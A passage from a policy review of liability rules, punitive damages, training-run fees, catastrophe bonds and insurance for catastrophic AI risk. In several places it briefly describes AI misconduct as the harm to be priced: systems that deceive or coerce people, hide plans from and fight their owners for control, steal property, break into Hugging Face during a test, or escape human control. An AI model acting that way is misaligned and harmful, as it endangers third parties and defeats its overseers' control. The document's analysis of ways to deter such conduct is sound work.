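Hanson is less worried about an imminent AI catastrophe than some of his readers, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if he was right and help a lot if he was wrong. In *Foom Liability* he considers an AI system that rapidly improves itself, hides its plans from its owners and finally kills everyone. For each disaster like this, he reasons, there should be many near misses in which the system fails to hide or isn't capable enough to do great damage. If near misses were expensive, companies would work to prevent them, and much of that work would also prevent the disaster. He would hold owners strictly liable, require insurance, and set the damages at

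$$D=(M+H)\times F^{N}.$$

$D$ is the amount the owner owes and $H$ is the harm to the victims. $N$ is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
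- it stole other people's property

Lawmakers would choose the other two numbers, $M$ and $F$. $M$ is a sum greater than zero, so a near miss costs something even if it harms almost no one. $F$ is a multiplier greater than one.

Suppose that $M$ is $1 million, $F$ is 3 and the victims lost $10 million. With two conditions met, the owner owes $99 million, and with five, about $2.7 billion. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but a great deal of money would depend on how many conditions they found were met. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, both sides might agree that the system acted as an agent and then argue for months about the owner's monitoring. The monitoring condition also brings back the question of fault, which strict liability was supposed to remove. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that giving them equal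 weight is arbitrary.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. In his standard example, an AI system is running a trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky, because it could not have been confident beforehand that a system willing to do this would do nothing worse. Weil would make it pay for the catastrophe it risked, and in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* he gives each victim's share as

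$$S=N\times\frac{C_P}{C_T}\times\frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

$N$ is now a sum of money, the expected damage from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, whereas Hanson's $N$ was a count. $C_P$ is this victim's ordinary compensation, and $C_T$ is the total for all the harm that the developer could compensate. $E_P$ measures how far preventing this victim's injury would also prevent the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, $E_P$ is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. $E_A$ is the average of this measure over all the injuries. The last fraction therefore increases the share of the money that goes to victims whose injuries could have been prevented by the precautions that most reduce the risk of catastrophe.

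Take the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, for which $N$ is $80 billion. If one victim lost $1 million out of a total of $100 million, and the injuries are all equally related to the catastrophe, then

$$S=\$80\text{ billion}\times\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$100\text{ million}}\times 1=\$800\text{ million}.$$

That is a strange windfall for someone who lost $1 million, and Weil suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

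The developer would owe $80 billion in all. A few of the largest technology companies might be able to pay that, but Weil believes that insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would cost $8 trillion, which is more than anyone could pay. A company that can find $10 billion can pay for an extinction risk of at most 1 in 8 million. With $1 trillion, the limit of insurability that Weil assumed in his paper, it could pay for a risk of 1 in 80,000. Above that the company is judgment-proof again, and any further risk costs it nothing. Weil conceded to Filan that an award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe were something like 50 per cent, but on these figures awards become too big to collect at far lower probabilities.

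Weil also admits that his method works badly if developers don't expect warning shots, by which he means smaller harms that a court can still compensate. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody could sue beforehand. The method also has trouble when a warning shot is possible but uncertain. Suppose there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the system will first do $100 million of ordinary harm. If the developer would then owe $80 billion, its expected cost is $8 billion, which is a tenth of the right incentive. The formula can correct for this if $C_T$ is the harm expected in advance, which is $10 million here, but the total bill is then $800 billion. Weil suggests that courts could instead use the harm that actually occurred, which keeps the bill smaller but leaves the incentive too weak.

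A developer might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. It would gain little as long as some injuries remained, because the whole of $N$ would be charged to those, but a developer that prevented every injury would pay nothing.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections, the first of which is legal. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. The award above is 800 times the victim's loss. Trout thinks such awards might be unconstitutional and would require a change to tort law as a whole. Weil largely agrees that courts are unlikely to do this on their own, and looks to legislatures to make the change. Trout adds that injuries related to the catastrophe might be hard to find, which is similar to Weil's worry about warning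 shots.

He also objects that courts would estimate the risk erratically, without using all the available information, and that the signal to companies would be so indirect that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil answers that juries can be erratic as long as they are right on average. This is true only for a company that could pay any award. Suppose a company worth $50 billion faces an equal chance of a $20 billion or a $140 billion award. The average award is the correct $80 billion, but the company would lose only $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. It would lose the full $50 billion if the award were always $80 billion, so erratic juries weaken the incentive even when they aren't biased.

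### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes a fee collected in advance, much like the public charge for laboratories. A developer would pay it to the government for each large training run, the process of building a new model from data, and in return the government would cover losses too large for insurers. The fee would depend on the amount of computing, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. An agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

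Nobody can check such answers against a record of past disasters, so Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward the experts. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 per cent of the experts put the chance of some disaster above 1 in 1,000, although on average they had predicted that only 25 per cent would. Those 40 per cent earn a bonus. This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so each expert should expect the rest to underestimate how common his own view is. The method depends on experts expecting most of the others to be honest too.

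Developers have a reason to give low estimates. Trout would outnumber them with independent experts and fine them for collusion, and he might ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger, since its answer would still raise its rivals' fees. The method would also reward honest experts for agreeing even if they all misjudged the danger in the same way.

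A fee based on computing has another weakness, which Trout points out in the old nuclear scheme. The government based the charge for its guarantee on a reactor's maximum power, so operators could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. If the AI fee depended only on computing, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. Trout mentions fees for individual developers, but the experts would then have to judge each company's safety work. Weil doubts that anyone can do this well before a system has failed.

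The fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would be $80 billion, which most developers couldn't pay. Those developers wouldn't train the model, whereas a developer that can't pay damages has already taken the risk. For the largest risks, this seems a decisive advantage over punitive damages, provided the risk estimate is reasonably accurate.

There is less reason to trust the government with that estimate when the risk is extinction. Governments usually end up paying for disasters, so they save money if companies pay beforehand or take more care. Trout notes that this doesn't apply to extinction, because no government would be left to pay. Governments are then as judgment-proof as companies, and an agency that set the fee too low would never have to pay for the mistake. No one would survive to collect on the guarantee either, so this part of the fee is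 really a tax, and Trout calls the scheme a tax at one point.

He would spend the revenue on safety research, which companies tend to underfund because their rivals can use the results. The government would add to developers' own contributions, giving the most to projects that several developers support. Under the standard matching formula, a project with one $4 million contribution gets nothing extra, while a project with four contributions of $1 million gets another $12 million.

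### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, as Farquhar and colleagues had for nuclear power. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a high return each year. If a predefined disaster occurred, some or all of their money would go towards paying for the damage.

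Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year. Investors also want extra payment for a risk that is new and hard to model, and Reti and Weil set this at four to six times the expected loss. The developer would therefore pay 2 per cent plus 8 to 12 per cent, for a total of 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million in premiums would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover.

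That is at most a quarter of one per cent of the $200 billion in Trout's paper. At $10 million a life, it would compensate for 35 to 50 deaths. Reti and Weil hope the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is only 2.5 per cent of Trout's figure. The bonds do avoid the judgment-proof problem for the amount they cover, because the money is set aside in advance.

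Reti and Weil also want to encourage safety with a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of each developer. The sums look too small to do that. A developer paying $10 million a year can save at most $10 million a year by being safer, and Reti and Weil say the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

Defining the disaster that triggers payment would also be hard. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be quick, but might release the money when little harm had occurred. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass some total. Nobody would then have to prove which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of harm caused by careless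 ones.

If investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the danger may be greater than developers or regulators have assumed. Their refusal could also mean that investors don't know how to estimate the danger, or that they already own a lot of technology shares, which would probably fall in the same disaster.

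## Can insurers price AI risk, and does the law make them?

Farquhar and colleagues wanted insurers to price the risk of research because an insurer loses money if it charges too little. Trout's plan for AI developers relies on the same motive. But an insurer can also avoid losses without making anyone safer, by refusing to cover a risk or by hiring lawyers who defeat the victims' claims.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

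Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. To prevent losses, an insurer can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it meets a safety standard, or charge it less for taking precautions.

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage but could pay only $1 billion. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected damage a year.

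| Insurance | What the developer saves each year by halving the risk | Does it buy the measure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium based on risk | $50 million | Yes |
| Full cover, with a premium based on revenue | Nothing | No |

In the last case, insurance has made things worse, because without it the developer would at least have bought a $3 million measure that worked equally well.

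Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm third parties. A company already has some reason to avoid injuring its own customers, because it tends to lose them when it does. A frontier AI developer has less reason to prevent a disaster that harms other people, since it is racing its rivals and would go bankrupt before paying for most of the damage. Its rivals would also get much of the benefit of its safety research. Trout compares this last problem to fire safety. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, so a homeowner who thinks only of his own house spends too little on fire resistance, while an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to pay for more.

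### Evidence from nuclear power and cybersecurity

The best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from nuclear power. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that in the 1970s insurers put the rate of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years rather than one every 200. Only the insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and sell AI cover, but he did this research before joining and the company did not fund it.

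The insurers may have been cautious rather than skilful. American nuclear insurers sell liability cover through a joint company, so they could overestimate the risk without losing customers to a cheaper rival. They also didn't have to price the largest losses, because the law capped what they would pay. Trout partly credits insurers for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants, but government regulators also supervised those plants, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

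Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI to repeat the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar attacks. American companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, so insurers had little data to learn from. They assessed customers with long questionnaires that often missed whether a safeguard was working properly. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security paid as much as before, as in the last row of the table. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

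Insurers also supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. These lawyers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims used the record in court. This may have saved the insurers money, but it kept them from learning which safeguards work.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls to require, such as a second proof of identity besides a password. He also argues that AI is easier to test than a nuclear plant, because testers can attack a live system cheaply. According to the CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then underwriters had no infrastructure for verifying what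 customers told them.

Trout's better reply is that even crude premiums can reduce risk if insurers get the average right. In the example, the fair premium for full cover is $100 million a year, but an uninsured developer expects to lose only $10 million. An activity that earns $60 million is therefore worth doing only if the developer is uninsured. Insurance would lead the developer to do less dangerous activity, even if it took no more care. But this works only if premiums rise with the amount of dangerous activity, which revenue measures poorly. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, which brought in no revenue.

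Trout recommends disclosure laws and strict liability for catastrophes so that insurers spend on safety instead of lawyers. Under strict liability, a company must pay regardless of fault, so it gains little by hiding evidence of fault. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories also changed in other ways over those years, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

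Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that supporters of strict liability often leave out the cost of duplicate insurance. Many victims already have health insurance. If the developer must also insure against the same hospital bills, customers pay for both policies, one directly and the other through higher prices. For example, if strict liability prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $30 million to the cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be $10 million worse off.

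Geistfeld's argument is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries to customers. It has less force when the victims are strangers who never bought the product and so don't pay the higher price, or when a catastrophe could bankrupt the victims' own insurers. It is therefore a reason to limit strict liability to catastrophes and near misses, as Trout's 2024 plan did.

How well insurers can price AI risk depends on how the AI is used. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that self-driving cars should be manageable for insurers, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. Cyber insurance is the closer precedent for the chatbots and agents that ordinary businesses use, since the customers are many, their systems differ, and most failures stay private. Catastrophes at frontier developers look more like nuclear accidents, because insurers would have only a few companies to inspect, and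 each could cause a loss large enough to justify sending experts.

But a nuclear plant runs for decades, and AI systems change much faster. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a year after inspecting a developer, an insurer would be covering agents that could handle tasks eight times as long. The nuclear precedent suggests that insurers would have a motive to investigate, but it gives much less reason to think their findings would stay true for the length of a policy.

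### What insurers were willing to cover in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI spread and don't mention it, so they generally cover the damage it causes. But CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from coverage, and cites an April news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Approval only allows an insurer to add the exclusion, so most existing policies may still cover AI until renewal.

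A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly been unable to get more than about $300 million of cover. If the developer in the example had that much, it and its insurer could together lose $1.3 billion. Halving the risk would save them $6.5 million a year, so the $20 million measure still wouldn't be worth buying.

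CSIS argues that many businesses effectively need insurance to operate, because customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. It calls insurers the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. That may be true of a hospital or bank that wants to use AI, but it isn't true of frontier developers, who have kept building more powerful systems without adequate cover. A refusal to insure would stop a developer only if the law made insurance compulsory, as Farquhar and colleagues proposed for laboratories.

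Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors that a single insurer, or even the entire insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to pay for one. Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

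*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, estimates that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on safety standards. Trout's employer led the paper, with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. If the insurer in the example stood to lose $5 billion, halving the risk would save it $25 million a year, so it would have a reason to insist on the $20 million measure and could influence the developer's choices.

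It would still be small compared with the worst disasters. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, and that of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. He and his co-authors don't expect ordinary insurance to cover biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure or AI systems that escape human control. For these risks, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government support, special liability rules and perhaps an insurer owned by the developers.

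Proposals also differ on who should inspect the developers. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers no longer have to trust what customers tell them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that such an organisation loses no money when it approves a dangerous system, and would require developers to carry liability insurance so that an insurer does lose money. The objection is sound, but at 2026 coverage limits an insurer would lose at most a few hundred million dollars, however bad the disaster. Insurers would probably need the independent checks as well.

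### A mutual insurer and compulsory estimates

A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures. Dattani, Trout and another colleague at the AI Underwriting Company propose one for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that lawsuits can't do this well because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement between lawyers without an expert investigation.

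Suppose five developers like the one in the example form a mutual and share every loss equally. A member that halves its risk prevents $50 million of expected losses, but its share of the saving is only $10 million, so it wouldn't buy the $20 million measure by itself. The other four members would save the remaining $40 million, so they have a reason to make the measure a condition of membership. The mutual could also cut that member's premium by $50 million. Some nuclear operators already insure each other this way, through a company called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

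Developers might not join a mutual voluntarily. Trout expects the largest technology companies to use captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive has little independence and brings in no outside money, so Trout would require developers to have catastrophe cover from an insurer that isn't a captive. If the companies still formed no mutual, the government could make ordinary insurers provide the cover jointly. Making developers share liability for damage that one of them can't pay for could also encourage a mutual (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete with each other.

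A mutual gives rivals a financial reason to watch each other, which neither lawsuits nor ordinary insurance provides. But its money comes from the same few companies it insures. A large AI disaster would probably frighten away customers and investors across the industry, so the members would have to pay when they could least afford to. Members might also use safety standards to keep out new competitors. Trout notes that US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but that the mutual still couldn't exclude developers arbitrarily.

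Any insurer needs some way to estimate losses that have never happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses. Each year, as part of the programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

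Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the same exercise for AI. In the terrorism programme, all but the smallest insurers have had to respond since 2017, and at least 90 per cent do. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI catastrophe could be far larger and harder to predict than a terrorist attack, but point out that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage. For example, the loss of a hospital's records costs about the same whether or not AI was involved.

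This would be cheap and useful, but it would estimate only the size of the loss. Insurers also need the probability to set a price, and the exercise asks them to assume that the attack has happened. They could agree that an AI-assisted cyberattack would cost $200 billion without knowing whether its yearly chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The fair premium would be $2 billion in the first case and $2 million in the second. The questions would also need to change, because the terrorism exercise asks each insurer about its own losses, and an insurer that had excluded AI damage could truthfully answer zero.

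### The law in December 2026

No law in California, the European Union or at the US federal level requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe. California came closest to a special liability rule with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms, but would not have required insurance. Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but does not create a new right to compensation or require insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff note that a developer would pay a penalty of at most $1 million, even after an incident with over 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths amount to a loss of $500 million, so the penalty is far too small to act as a price on the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff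 still prefer SB 53, because its reports could eventually give insurers and regulators the data they lack.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to rewrite SB 1047 so that the state would act mostly after a catastrophe, and the quality of a developer's safety plan would help decide whether it had taken reasonable care. This is a form of negligence liability, so victims would have had to prove fault, which is difficult. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by November 2026 the company was asking for mandatory checks on AI and had delayed training its next model. Checks alone don't make developers liable or require them to buy insurance, though insurers could use the results.

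The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped victims prove fault by making companies disclose evidence and by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. It would not have introduced strict liability or compulsory insurance. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate revision of EU product liability law extends strict liability for defects to software, including AI, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't require insurance and, like American product liability law, would probably not cover an accident during a developer's internal tests.

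In the United States, the Trump administration has preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who argue that existing law would work better. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force warned developers that they must disclose and repair any harm their models cause. But the administration created no new liability and no duty to insure, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the business using the model should pay.

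A month later the task force changed direction and advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report security incidents, according to an unnamed official in Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. The advice concerns action by regulators, so it shouldn't prevent victims from suing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That could cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was not a customer of the system that attacked it. The article mentions no insurance requirement. Without one, a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would remain judgment-proof. Most of the draft's measures would take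 effect after 18 months.
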